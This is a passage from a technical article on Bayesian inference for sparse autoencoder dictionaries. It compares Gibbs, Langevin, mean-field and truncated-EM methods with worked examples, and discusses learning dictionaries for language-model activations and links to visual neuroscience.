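When h₂ is far below zero, this is h₁, and only the match with d₁ matters. When h₂ lies well inside the range from 0 to 8.1, it is close to h₁ − h₂, so it depends on how much better d₁ matches x than d₂ does. The direction in which x provides evidence therefore changes with x. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a latent's vector is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other dictionary vector, no function of a single projection of x equals the latent's inclusion probability for every x.

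### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling replaces the sum with a random walk over supports. It goes through the latents in turn, calculates the probability that each is on given the current state of all the others, and sets it to on or off at random with that probability. For binary latents, the log-odds at each step are

ln(π/(1 − π)) + dᵢ·(x − Σ zⱼdⱼ)/σ² − ‖dᵢ‖²/2σ²

where the sum covers every latent except i. The middle term compares dᵢ with whatever the other active latents have left unexplained. After many sweeps through the dictionary, the share of sweeps in which a latent was on estimates its inclusion probability. The samples also show which latents tend to appear together or replace each other.

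In the two-latent example, the log-odds are 1.106 − 8.1zⱼ. An active latent switches off with probability 0.25, and the other then usually switches on. The walk moves from one latent to the other about every five sweeps, so a few thousand sweeps recover the values in the table.

A sweep takes about nK multiplications for an activation vector with n entries, about the same as one pass through an SAE encoder. A thousand sweeps per token therefore take about as much computation as a thousand encoder passes. A thousand independent draws would estimate a probability of 0.43 to within about 0.016, but successive draws are correlated, so the estimate is less precise. *Scalable Bayesian shrinkage and uncertainty quantification in high-dimensional regression* (2017) measured this loss of precision for a spike-and-slab regression. For the noise variance, 10,000 iterations of a standard three-step sampler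 gave as much information as 2,977 independent draws. A two-step version raised this to 9,372.

When coefficients vary in strength, a sampler that alternates between coefficients and on/off states gets stuck, as Jiang (2023) shows in *From Estimation to Sampling for Bayesian Linear Regression with Spike-and-Slab Prior*. Once a latent is off, its coefficient is exactly zero, and a coefficient of exactly zero forces the latent to stay off. One solution is to integrate out the coefficients and sample supports using w(S). Mohamed and colleagues do something similar, sampling the on/off state and the value together and approximating the integral over the slab. Another solution is to replace the exact zero with a narrow Gaussian. A direct implementation then has to invert a K × K matrix at every iteration, although Jiang analyses a modified likelihood that needs only a matrix the size of the current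 support.

A more serious failure occurs when the peaks are far apart. If both dictionary vectors in the example are doubled in length, which has the same effect as halving the noise, each latent has an exact inclusion probability of almost 0.5. To move from one peak to the other, the sampler must first switch off the active latent. That leaves the input unexplained, so it happens only about once in 570,000 sweeps. A run of 10,000 sweeps has a 98% chance of never moving between the peaks. Such a run would look stable, but it would estimate an inclusion probability of 1.00 for one latent and 0.00 for the other.

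*Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026) tests its sampler on a similar case, a regression with 30 coefficients in which two columns are identical. The posterior for those two columns' coefficients has peaks near (25, 0) and (0, 25). The sampler runs chains confined to separate regions and combines them with tempering, which flattens the posterior to make moves between peaks easier.

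A simpler check is to start several chains in different places and compare their results. Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, ran six chains per data set and compared them using the Gelman–Rubin factor, which is close to 1 when chains agree and much larger than 2 when they are stuck in different places. Half of their sampler's proposals swap an active latent for an inactive one. In the example, a swap from one peak to the other would always be accepted, because the two peaks are equally high. But the sampler chooses the pair at random, so with 16,384 latents and one active, only one swap proposal in 16,383 would make that move.

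### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling works on the coefficients directly. It defines the energy of a code as its negative log posterior, which for a Laplace prior is E(z) = ‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² + bΣ|zᵢ|, and repeats the step

z ← z − η∇E(z) + √(2η) × (standard Gaussian noise)

With a small enough step size η, the noise makes the codes visited samples from the posterior; without it, this would be gradient descent to the MAP code. Each step multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to compute the reconstruction and once to compute the gradient, so it takes about twice as much computation as a Gibbs sweep but updates every coefficient at once.

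A Laplace posterior has a single peak, so the sampler can't get stuck on one side. In the two-latent example, with b = 1 and non-negative coefficients, the peak is at 0.44 for both latents. The density is almost flat along the line from (0.88, 0) to (0, 0.88), falling only to 84% of its peak value at the ends. The typical code contains some of each latent, whereas the binary model gives a probability of 0.0004 to both being active. This disagreement comes from the priors, so running the sampler for longer would not remove it. As with any Laplace prior, both inclusion probabilities are exactly 1.

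Overlap slows Langevin sampling even when there is only one peak. The energy here curves 19 times as steeply when both coefficients change together as when one replaces the other. The step size must be small enough for the steep direction, so exploring the shallow one takes correspondingly more steps. At a cosine of 0.99, the ratio is 199. Steps that are too large also distort the result. If we ignore the boundary at zero, a step size of η = 0.05 makes the variance in the steep direction 75% too large, and η = 0.005 makes it about 4% too large. An accept-or-reject test after each step removes this bias but requires more computation.

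Mohamed and colleagues rule out Hybrid Monte Carlo, a gradient-based method related to Langevin dynamics, because a spike has no gradient. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by running the dynamics on a continuous variable u and setting the coefficient to zero whenever u is below a threshold. For example, if u has a Laplace prior with b = 1, a threshold of 3 on its absolute value makes each latent active 5% of the time under this prior. The samples contain exact zeros, so counting how often each latent is nonzero gives its inclusion probability.

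Exact zeros also bring back the separate peaks. While a coefficient is zero, small changes in u don't affect the reconstruction, so the gradient of the likelihood with respect to u is zero and only noise can move u across the threshold. Jiang notes that for standard gradient-based samplers, the mixing time can grow exponentially with the distance between peaks. Fang and colleagues attribute much of the slowness of sampling to simulating noise in small steps on digital hardware, and propose analog circuits that would use their own physical noise. These circuits would make each step faster but wouldn't reduce the number of steps needed to cross between distant peaks.

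### When samplers mix quickly and when they stall

The mixing time of a sampler is the number of steps it needs, from any starting point, to bring its distribution close to the posterior. Results about mixing time come from regression, where the columns of the data matrix correspond to dictionary vectors and the measurements to the n entries of x. Yang and colleagues proved that their flip-and-swap sampler mixes quickly if either every active coefficient is larger than some multiple of σ√(log K), for dictionary vectors of length one, or the whole signal is so weak that the prior outweighs it. The mixing time then grows in proportion to K, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof also requires the prior to cap the number of active latents.

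There is no such guarantee between the two situations. Yang and colleagues constructed a case in which the posterior concentrates on the correct support but the mixing time grows exponentially with K, so a concentrated posterior can still be hard to sample. In their simulations with independent columns, the chains converged at every signal strength. When neighbouring columns had a correlation of 0.37, the chains converged poorly at intermediate strength with 500 measurements but well with 1,000.

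*Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2021) made the number of steps independent of K by choosing each move according to the posterior probabilities of neighbouring supports, under the same assumptions as Yang and colleagues. Jiang builds on the analysis of a Gibbs sampler in *Approximate spectral gaps for Markov chains mixing times in high dimensions* (2019) and assumes a starting point that includes every active coefficient and few others. Even then, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the overlap between columns.

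Kumar and colleagues object that these guarantees don't cover the cases where a posterior would be useful. When the signal is strong, one support has nearly all the probability, and when it is weak, the posterior nearly matches the prior. Their 2025 algorithm works at any signal strength. It first finds the obviously active coefficients with a standard sparse recovery method and subtracts their contribution. It then samples the remaining coefficients from a simple distribution that treats them as independent apart from a cap on their number, and corrects the result with an accept-or-reject step.

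This requires more than roughly k³ log³ K measurements for k active coefficients. *High-Magnetization Sampling at Low Temperatures* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) lowered the requirement to k^1.5 log² K + k log³ K for random Gaussian columns. About k log K measurements are enough to compute a single good estimate, but it is still unknown whether sampling is feasible with so few. An earlier method, from *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition* (2024), needs the number of measurements to grow in proportion to K. Widening a dictionary increases K but does not lengthen the activation vector, so that condition eventually fails.

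Even the newest condition is hard to meet for an SAE. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries. With 16,384 latents, 32 of them active, and every unspecified constant set to 1, the 2025 condition requires about 30 million entries and the 2026 condition about 46,000, while a single estimate requires only about 310. The real constants could change these figures considerably.

The assumptions about overlap may matter more. One condition in the 2025 proof implies that no two unit-length dictionary vectors have a cosine above 1/(4k), which is 0.008 for k = 32 active latents. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the pair in the worked example has 0.9. The proof therefore does not cover dictionaries whose vectors overlap enough to make it uncertain which of two latents is active. A sampler may still work well on such dictionaries, but researchers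 would have to test this.

### Mean-field updates

Sheikh and colleagues note that applications with many latents have mostly used variational methods instead of sampling. These methods find the best approximation to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions. The mean-field family treats all latents as independent given x. According to Ray and Szabó, this replaces 2^K support weights with K inclusion probabilities and discards information about whether two latents tend to be active together or only one at a time.

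For binary latents, let rᵢ be the approximate inclusion probability of latent i. The method chooses the r values that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximation q to the posterior p, which is the average of ln(q/p) over supports drawn from q. The terms that contain rᵢ are

rᵢ ln(rᵢ/π) + (1 − rᵢ) ln((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − π)) − rᵢ(dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ rⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ)/σ²

with the sum again over all other latents. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

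ln(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + (dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ rⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ)/σ²

This is the Gibbs formula with the sampled state zⱼ replaced by the probability rⱼ. In the two-latent example, the right-hand side is 1.106 − 8.1rⱼ. If r₂ starts at 0, the first update gives r₁ = 0.751, the next gives r₂ = 0.007, and then r₁ falls to 0.741. The values settle at r₁ = 0.740 and r₂ = 0.0075, while the exact probability is 0.43 for both.

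The starting point and the order of updates determine which latent dominates. If both start at 0.05, the latent updated first dominates. If both start at 0.5, the latent updated first drops to 0.05 and the other dominates. There is also a balanced solution with both at 0.26, but it is unstable, so the slightest difference between the two latents grows until one dominates.

The confident solutions are the best in the mean-field family, so better optimisation would not help. If both latents had their correct inclusion probability of 0.43, the mean-field approximation would treat them as independent and give a probability of 0.18 to both being active, compared with 0.0004 under the true posterior. The KL divergence penalises this mismatch heavily, and is 1.13 for the correct inclusion probabilities but 0.55 for the confident solutions.

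The approximation gives the favored latent a probability of 0.74, close to 0.75, the exact probability that the first latent is active given that the second is off. In effect, it treats one latent as off and computes the probability that the other is active. On inputs like this one, latents assigned a probability of 0.74 and latents assigned 0.01 would both be active 43% of the time. The approximation also puts the probability that at least one latent is active at 0.74 instead of the exact 0.86.

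Even when the input favours one latent, the algorithm can assign the other a higher probability. If x = d₁, the exact probabilities are 0.62 for the first latent and 0.25 for the second. When both start at 0.05 and the second is updated first, the values settle at 0.04 and 0.58. Updating the first latent first gives 0.82 and less than 0.01, which ranks the latents correctly but is still too confident. Ray and Szabó found the same sensitivity in simulated regressions, where a poor update order could leave the algorithm stuck at a bad solution. They recommend updating the coefficients with the largest preliminary estimates first. This gives the correct ranking when x = d₁, but it doesn't determine which latent to update first for the midway input, where the two estimates are equal.

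Mean-field updates are popular because they need far fewer sweeps than Gibbs sampling, and each sweep takes about the same amount of compute. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, Vafaii and colleagues used 10 steps per input for their own method, which adjusts all latents gradually and simultaneously, and 20 for a more conventional mean-field baseline. Vafaii and colleagues call the competition between overlapping latents explaining away, while Sheikh and colleagues write that mean-field methods ignore explaining away. Both descriptions are accurate, because the term −Σ rⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ makes one latent's probability fall as another's rises, but the final approximation doesn't record that the two are alternatives. Vafaii and colleagues list adding pairwise interactions as future work.

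Running the updates from several starting points at least shows the problem. In the midway example, half of the runs would favour one latent and half the other, and averaging the two solutions gives 0.37 for both, much closer to 0.43. With thousands of latents, many groups may be ambiguous at once, and a few restarts will cover only some of the combinations.

Ray and Szabó also proved that the mean-field posterior converges to the true coefficients at the optimal rate when the prior has a Laplace slab and the columns satisfy conditions that limit their overlap. This guarantee covers the error in the estimated coefficients and predictions as the problem grows, but not whether the inclusion probabilities are calibrated when two columns explain the same input almost equally well.

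## Learning the dictionary under a Bayesian model

The calculations so far assumed that the dictionary D, the prior rates and the noise level were known. For a language model, researchers must learn all three from activation vectors. The Bayesian approach chooses the values that make the observed vectors most probable, averaging over every code z that could have produced them. This average requires the posterior, so a poor approximation to the posterior also distorts the dictionary.

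### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the posterior over codes for every training input under the current dictionary. The M-step holds those posteriors fixed and finds the dictionary, rates and noise level that fit them best. Sheikh and colleagues derive these updates for a spike-and-slab model with a Gaussian slab. With ⟨·⟩ for the posterior average on one input and sums over all training inputs, the dictionary update is

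D ← (Σ x⟨z⟩ᵀ)(Σ ⟨zzᵀ⟩)⁻¹

The dictionary update is ordinary least squares with posterior averages in place of known codes. The new rate of each latent is its average inclusion probability. The new noise variance is the mean squared residual, also taken over the posterior. With an exact E-step, no iteration can lower the likelihood, but EM may stop at a local optimum.

The diagonal of ⟨zzᵀ⟩ includes the posterior variance of each coefficient, and its other entries depend on how often two latents are active together.

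When the E-step uses an approximate posterior q, EM maximises a different quantity, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = ln p(x | D) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

The second term is the KL divergence from the previous section. Learning can therefore raise the ELBO either by fitting the data better or by finding a dictionary whose posteriors are easier to approximate.

### How MAP codes distort the dictionary

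The approximation that takes the least compute is to replace the posterior with its peak, the MAP code. Under a Laplace prior, this makes the dictionary vectors grow without bound, because doubling every vector and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty.

A single latent with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 illustrates the problem, although it isn't sparse. If the current vector has length d, the MAP coefficient is dy/(d² + σ²), where y is the component of the input along the vector. Putting this into the least-squares update gives a new length of d + σ²/d, whatever the data. With σ = 1, a length of 3 becomes 3.33, then 3.63, and about 14.5 after a hundred updates. The correct update adds the posterior variance, σ²/(d² + σ²), to the squared coefficient in the denominator. With enough data, this update leaves the true length unchanged.

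Fixing the length of each vector stops the growth, but the directions can still be wrong. The two overlapping vectors in the previous section had length 3 and cosine 0.9, with noise 1. If exactly one is active in each input, each equally often, MAP inference assigns every input to the nearer vector. Noise pushes some inputs past the midpoint, and these are assigned to the wrong vector, which makes the averages of the two groups too far apart. Even starting from the true dictionary, one update lowers the cosine from 0.90 to 0.80. Further updates don't change it, and neither does rescaling the vectors to length 3. Updating with exact posterior averages would leave the true vectors unchanged. The bias is a problem for a dictionary meant to describe superposition, because it makes overlapping features look more distinct than they are.

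### Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, trace the length problem to the original sparse coding algorithm. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to D is the posterior average of (x − Dz)zᵀ/σ². Olshausen and Field had evaluated this expression only at the posterior's peak, so they needed a separate step to rescale the vectors until the coefficients had the variance set by the prior.

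Lewicki and Olshausen instead fit a Gaussian around the MAP code ẑ, which statisticians call a Laplace approximation (it has nothing to do with the Laplace prior). Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the negative log posterior at ẑ. The dictionary then changes in proportion to

(x − Dẑ)ẑᵀ − DH⁻¹

The first term is Olshausen and Field's rule. The second term shortens the dictionary vectors, more so when their coefficients are uncertain, which makes the rescaling step unnecessary.

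Lewicki and Sejnowski had earlier worked out the method for a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak has no finite curvature, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*. They smoothed the peak and simplified the update so that it needed no matrix inverse. The simplification assumes that dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular, which holds for random vectors in many dimensions but not for a pair with cosine 0.9. In small tests with three or four sources mixed into two channels, the learned directions matched the true ones every time, usually in fewer than 20 iterations, but the lengths were less accurate. They also trained 128 vectors on 64-sample segments of one person's speech. The learned dictionary needed 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size.

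Lewicki and Olshausen applied the method to photographs of natural scenes, with up to 288 vectors for patches of 144 pixels. Because the approximation gives an estimate of the likelihood, they could compare dictionaries by the number of bits per pixel needed to encode new patches. For patches of 64 pixels, a learned dictionary of 64 vectors needed 4.69 bits per pixel, a Fourier dictionary needed 5.48, and a learned dictionary of 128 vectors needed 6.28. They think the larger dictionary did worse probably because the prior treats coefficients as independent, which becomes less accurate as the dictionary grows. SAE dictionaries are often far larger relative to their inputs, and their penalties also treat coefficients as independent.

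The Laplace prior, which already rules out useful inclusion probabilities, also described the learned coefficients poorly. Olshausen and Millman, in *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, noticed that coefficients in an earlier model fell into two groups, one near zero and one spread over larger values. They replaced the prior with a narrow Gaussian for inactive latents and a wide one for active latents, and learned both along with the dictionary. For each image patch, they ran 40 Gibbs sweeps over the on/off states, with 10 more for initialisation, and calculated the integrals over coefficients exactly. This was enough to learn a dictionary of 128 vectors for 64-pixel patches. The prior was not sparse at first and became sparse during training, so the sparsity was learned from the images.

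Sampling can also run alongside learning. Fang and colleagues update the dictionary much more slowly than the codes, so the dictionary updates average over successive Langevin samples without a separate stage for collecting them.

### Spike-and-slab sparse coding on GPUs

*Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio, 2012) used a variational method because samplers were too slow for the thousands of latents that object recognition required. Its model, S3C, gives each latent its own prior activation rate, slab mean and slab width. It fixes the dictionary vectors at length one, since a longer vector with a narrower slab would describe the data equally well.

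The approximate posterior treats different latents as independent but models each latent's on/off state and strength jointly. Standard mean-field updates go through the latents one at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics processor (GPU), which is built for parallel work. S3C updates all latents at once, but overlapping latents can then all respond to the same unexplained signal and overshoot together. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore move each value only part of the way to its new optimum. They also limit any change of sign in a coefficient, since otherwise the values can grow without bound. After about 20 rounds of updates, the M-step takes a small gradient step on the dictionary, which worked better in practice than the exact solution.

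They trained more than 8,000 dictionary vectors on full colour images, with about 3,000 entries in each vector. For classification, they trained 1,600 latents on patches of 6 × 6 pixels, averaged the approximate inclusion probabilities over regions of each image, and gave the averages to a linear classifier. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, the classifier reached 51.3% accuracy in cross-validation. The best competing features reached 49.1% under the same procedure, and ordinary sparse coding reached 48.7%, even though only the competitors had their settings tuned. With a richer method of combining regions, S3C scored 53.7% on the test set, slightly below the best published result of 54.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and ten times as many labelled examples per class, S3C scored 78.3%, about the same as sparse coding at 78.8%.

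S3C also won a 2011 transfer learning challenge with an accuracy of 48.6% on ten classes. The entry learned its features from 100,000 unlabelled images and its classifier from 120 labelled ones, and did not use another 50,000 labelled images of other classes. These results show that approximate inclusion probabilities can be useful features when labels are scarce. But a classifier can learn to compensate for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the probabilities are well calibrated.

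### Truncated EM against the independence assumption

S3C's assumption that latents are independent in the posterior also affects the dictionary it learns. The assumption is inaccurate when dictionary vectors overlap, as in the earlier two-latent example. It is more accurate when the vectors are closer to perpendicular, so the ELBO can be higher for such vectors than for the true ones.

Sheikh and colleagues tested for this bias by comparing their own truncated EM with Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla's independent (or factored) method. For each input, truncated EM scores every latent by how well it would explain the input on its own, and shortlists the best. It then sums exactly over the supports within the shortlist, up to a maximum size, plus every support with a single active latent. For a dictionary of 256 latents and a shortlist of 10, of which at most 8 can be active, it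 sums over 1,013 supports plus the remaining single-latent ones, instead of all 2²⁵⁶. In tests with 10 and 12 latents, where the researchers could compute the full posterior, the retained supports held more than 99% of the probability on average.

The first comparison used source separation, which means recovering signals such as voices from recordings that mix them. Sheikh and colleagues made the mixing directions progressively less perpendicular. Truncated EM recovered the directions more accurately than the factored method on two of three benchmarks and matched it on the third. With noise added to a mixture of 20 speech signals, the factored method got worse as the directions became less perpendicular, while truncated EM improved. This is the result expected from the bias, although the effect of noise varied across data sets.

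The second comparison was removing noise from a photograph of a house, cut into 62,001 overlapping patches of 64 pixels each. The scores are in decibels, and higher is better.

| Method | Noise 15 | Noise 25 | Noise 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored variational | 34.29 | 31.88 | 28.08 |
| Beta process | 34.19 | 31.89 | 27.85 |
| Truncated EM, 64 latents | 32.68 | 31.10 | 28.02 |
| Truncated EM, 256 latents | 33.78 | 32.01 | 28.35 |

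At the highest noise level, truncated EM outperforms the factored method by 0.27 decibels, or about 6% less squared error. The factored method is better at the lowest noise level and also when computing time is short. As the number of latents increased, the factored method stopped improving at 64, while truncated EM continued to improve up to 400 at the highest noise level. Sheikh and colleagues suggest that the factored method's bias is responsible, because larger dictionaries have to contain vectors that overlap more.

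### Shortlisting latents before sampling

Summing over every support in the shortlist limits how long the shortlist can be. In *Select-and-Sample for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, Sheikh and Lücke replace the sum with Gibbs sampling. They prove that sampling from the restricted posterior is the same as sampling from a small model that contains only the shortlisted latents, with all others fixed at zero. The sampler can then handle shortlists of 20 to 40 latents, however large the dictionary is.

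The shortlist can also improve learning. Sheikh and Lücke generated images of 5 × 5 pixels from ten horizontal and vertical bars. Gibbs sampling over all ten latents recovered every bar in 2 of 10 runs after 150 EM iterations. With a shortlist of five latents, it recovered every bar in 9 of 10 runs after 50 iterations. They attribute this to the shortlist making poor solutions with many active latents unstable, so that learning is less likely to settle in one.

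They then learned 10,000 dictionary vectors from a million image patches of 256 pixels, using shortlists of 20 latents and 50 samples per patch. The software could run on up to 1,000 processor cores. The model inferred an average of 6.2 active latents per patch, a number that L1 methods set indirectly through the penalty.

However, the scoring rule can leave active latents off the shortlist. Suppose an input contains a strong feature with coefficient 10 and a weak, perpendicular one with coefficient 3, and all latents share the same slab. Any inactive latent with a cosine above 0.3 to the strong feature's vector then scores higher than the weak latent. If the dictionary has enough of these inactive latents, they fill the shortlist. Scoring latents against the residual after subtracting the strong feature would find the weak one, but could leave out alternatives to the strong one. A shortlisting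 method for a language model would need to avoid both errors.

### Inferring the number of dictionary vectors

All these methods need a dictionary size in advance. In *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues infer the size with a beta process, a prior over an unlimited collection of dictionary vectors and their rates. A practical version sets a large maximum size K and draws each rate from a Beta(a/K, b(K − 1)/K) distribution. As K grows, most rates shrink towards zero, while the expected number of active latents per input stays close to a/b. During learning, vectors that explain little get rates near zero and drop out of the dictionary.

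Zhou and colleagues also infer the noise level, which can vary across an image, and use both Gibbs sampling and variational inference. *Nonparametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Analysis of Noisy and Incomplete Images*, a later paper by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, applies the truncated prior to images with missing pixels. In *Scalable Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary Learning*, Sertoglu and Paisley derive an EM algorithm that handles larger data sets by processing them in small batches.

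The inferred dictionary size still depends on the prior. With a = 5, b = 1 and a very large K, the expected number of distinct vectors in use under the prior is about 72 for a million inputs and only about 117 for eight billion. A vector that explains many inputs will stay in the dictionary anyway, but the choice of a and b affects whether a rarely used one does. This is a problem for language models, where many features may be rare.

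The number of vectors in use also isn't the number of true features. Truncated EM has no beta process, but when Sheikh and colleagues gave it 256 latents for the house image, it used only about 107 of them to a significant degree. Even so, starting with more latents improved the average result because the spare ones helped the algorithm avoid local optima.

### What neuroscience took from this work

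Neuroscientists treated the dictionaries as models of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. The learned vectors resemble the patterns that V1 cells respond to, which suggests that these cells form an efficient code for natural scenes. The match is only approximate. Lewicki and Olshausen found that their vectors were typically about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for V1 cells, and that the vectors responded to a broader range of spatial frequencies than the cells did. In the dictionary of 10,000 vectors, Sheikh and Lücke also found a few hundred curved patterns and a few tens of corners. Neuroscientists usually associate corners with later stages of visual processing, but these results suggest that V1 may represent some of them too.

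According to a second proposal, the neural sampling hypothesis, activity in V1 at each moment is a sample from the posterior over what the image contains. This would explain why a cell there responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, which researchers have often treated as noise. An ambiguous image should then produce more variable activity, and when an image has two competing explanations, the activity should alternate between them.

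One test of the hypothesis relies on the fact that if a model describes its inputs correctly, the average of its posteriors over all inputs equals its prior. With no visual input, a brain that samples should draw from the prior, so its spontaneous activity should have the same distribution as the activity evoked by natural scenes, averaged over many scenes. In 2011, Pietro Berkes, Gergő Orbán, Máté Lengyel and József Fiser compared the two distributions in recordings from the visual cortex of awake ferrets. The distributions became more similar as the animals matured, and in adults the match was closer for natural films than for artificial patterns.

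This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The wiring of the cortex shapes both kinds of activity and might make them similar even if the cortex isn't sampling. Agreement on average also doesn't show that the response to a particular image follows the right posterior.

### Uncertainty about the dictionary

Most of these methods report uncertainty about the code given one dictionary, p(z | x, D). A fully Bayesian method would also average over dictionaries, weighting each by its posterior probability, p(D | data). Suppose two dictionaries are equally plausible, and an input scores 4 on a latent in the first and 3.2 on the matching latent in the second. With the original settings of the one-latent example, the inclusion probabilities are 0.81 and 0.24, which average to 0.53. Someone who trained only one dictionary would report either 0.81 or 0.24 and wouldn't see that the two dictionaries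 disagree.

Some of this uncertainty comes from limited data. The error in a latent's unit-length vector would be about 16/√N after N activations if the codes were known, the latent had a strength of about 3 when active, and the noise were independent with standard deviation 1 in each of 2,304 entries. With eight billion training vectors, that error would be 0.006 for a latent active on one token in a thousand and 0.18 for one active on one token in a million. Not knowing the codes makes both errors larger, but sampling error is probably a serious problem only for rare latents.

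With 500 data points, truncated EM beat the factored method on all four source separation benchmarks that Sheikh and colleagues mixed with perpendicular directions. But with only 200, the factored method won on two of them. Sheikh and colleagues suggest that the factored method won there because it treats some of the model's parameters as uncertain.

More data does not remove the symmetries. Reordering the dictionary vectors, and the coefficients with them, gives the same reconstructions and the same prior probability. With K latents, the posterior over dictionaries therefore has K! identical copies of every solution, or about 10^61,936 for 16,384 latents. If the prior treats positive and negative coefficients alike, flipping the signs of a vector and its coefficient also changes nothing, which doubles the number of copies for each latent. Scaling is also a symmetry if the width of the slab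 is free to change, which is why S3C fixes the vectors' length.

These symmetries cause no problem when denoising an image, because reconstructions from different dictionaries can be averaged. But they complicate asking whether latent 7 is active, since latent 7 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 4,012 in another. Averaging the vectors would be meaningless, because every latent has the same average vector over all orderings. Researchers would first have to match latents across dictionaries, and sometimes there is no match, as when one dictionary splits a feature that another represents with a single vector.

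Local optima are a more serious obstacle because, unlike reordered copies, they can contain different features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as their average, while the other never activates. The error is well above zero, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it. EM can get stuck in a similar way, because if a latent's prior rate reaches zero, its inclusion probability is zero on every input and the next M-step sets the rate to zero again.

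Even perfect reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found the true features. Tang and colleagues prove that when there are more latents than features, many solutions can reduce an approximate reconstruction error, which considers one feature at a time, to zero. Some of these solutions recover none of the true features. On artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features and a ReLU SAE recovered none by the same strict criterion. A Bayesian model could rule out some wrong solutions, because a dictionary that needs more active latents to explain the same inputs is less probable under a sparse prior. However, if two dictionaries produce the same distribution of activation vectors, the data cannot distinguish them.

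Almost all methods keep a single dictionary rather than many samples from its posterior. A hundred dictionaries with 16,384 latents and 2,304 entries per vector would contain 3.8 billion numbers, and every new input would need a separate posterior over its code for each dictionary. A Gibbs sampler that also samples the dictionary, as some beta-process methods do, would in practice stay near one solution, because moving to another would mean changing many vectors and codes together. The spread of its samples would then reflect the sampling error in that solution but not the differences between solutions. Training several dictionaries from different starting points can reveal those differences, but how often a latent reappears also depends on the training algorithm, so this frequency isn't a posterior probability.

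## Training an encoder to output probabilities

Gibbs sampling, mean-field updates and truncated EM all repeat their calculation for every new input. An encoder replaces this with one pass through a trained network, which makes it practical to process billions of activation vectors. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because one training run replaces most of the computation that inference on later inputs would need. An SAE encoder works this way but returns a single code for each input. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) instead outputs the parameters of a distribution over codes. In a sparse VAE, coefficients drawn from that distribution can be exactly zero.

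### Building a sparse VAE

For each latent, the encoder outputs an inclusion probability r, a mean m and a variance s². With probability r, the coefficient comes from a Gaussian with that mean and variance; otherwise it is zero. As in the mean-field approximation, the latents are independent given x. *Variational Sparse Coding* (Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith, 2019) uses a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 to 3,000 units to compute these outputs. Its decoder is also a neural network, but the procedure is the same for the linear decoder Dz.

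Each training step starts by drawing a code. For every latent, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and a number ε from a standard Gaussian. The gate g is 1 if u exceeds 1 − r and 0 otherwise, and the coefficient is g(m + sε). The decoder reconstructs x from this code, and the program then adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the ELBO, which can also be written as

ELBO = (average of ln p(x | z) over codes from the encoder) − KL(q ‖ prior)

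The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and a few samples are enough to estimate it. The second penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior, and it has an exact formula when both are spike-and-slab.

To derive the formula, compare the two distributions at zero and away from it. At zero only the spikes count, so the ratio of the encoder's probability to the prior's is (1 − r)/(1 − π). Everywhere else only the slabs count, and the ratio is r/π times the ratio of the two Gaussian densities. Averaging the logarithm of these ratios over the encoder's distribution gives, for a slab with mean zero and standard deviation τ,

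KL = r ln(r/π) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − π)) + r[ln(τ/s) + (s² + m²)/2τ² − ½]

The first two terms compare the on/off probabilities. The bracket is the usual KL divergence between two Gaussians, multiplied by the probability that the latent is on. (The version that Tonolini and colleagues print leaves out the squares on two of the standard deviations. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, print it correctly for τ = 1.)

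In the one-latent example with a prior rate of 0.01, a slab of 3 and noise of 1, a score of 4 gives an exact posterior with r = 0.81, m = 3.6 and s² = 0.9. The reconstruction term is 1.95 and the KL is 4.40, which total 6.35. Setting r to 1 lowers the reconstruction term to 0.53 but raises the total to 6.56, and setting r to 0 gives a total of 8.01. The correct inclusion probability gives the lowest total, so an encoder that maximised the ELBO perfectly would output exact probabilities in this case, where no other latent overlaps.

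### Passing gradients through an on/off choice

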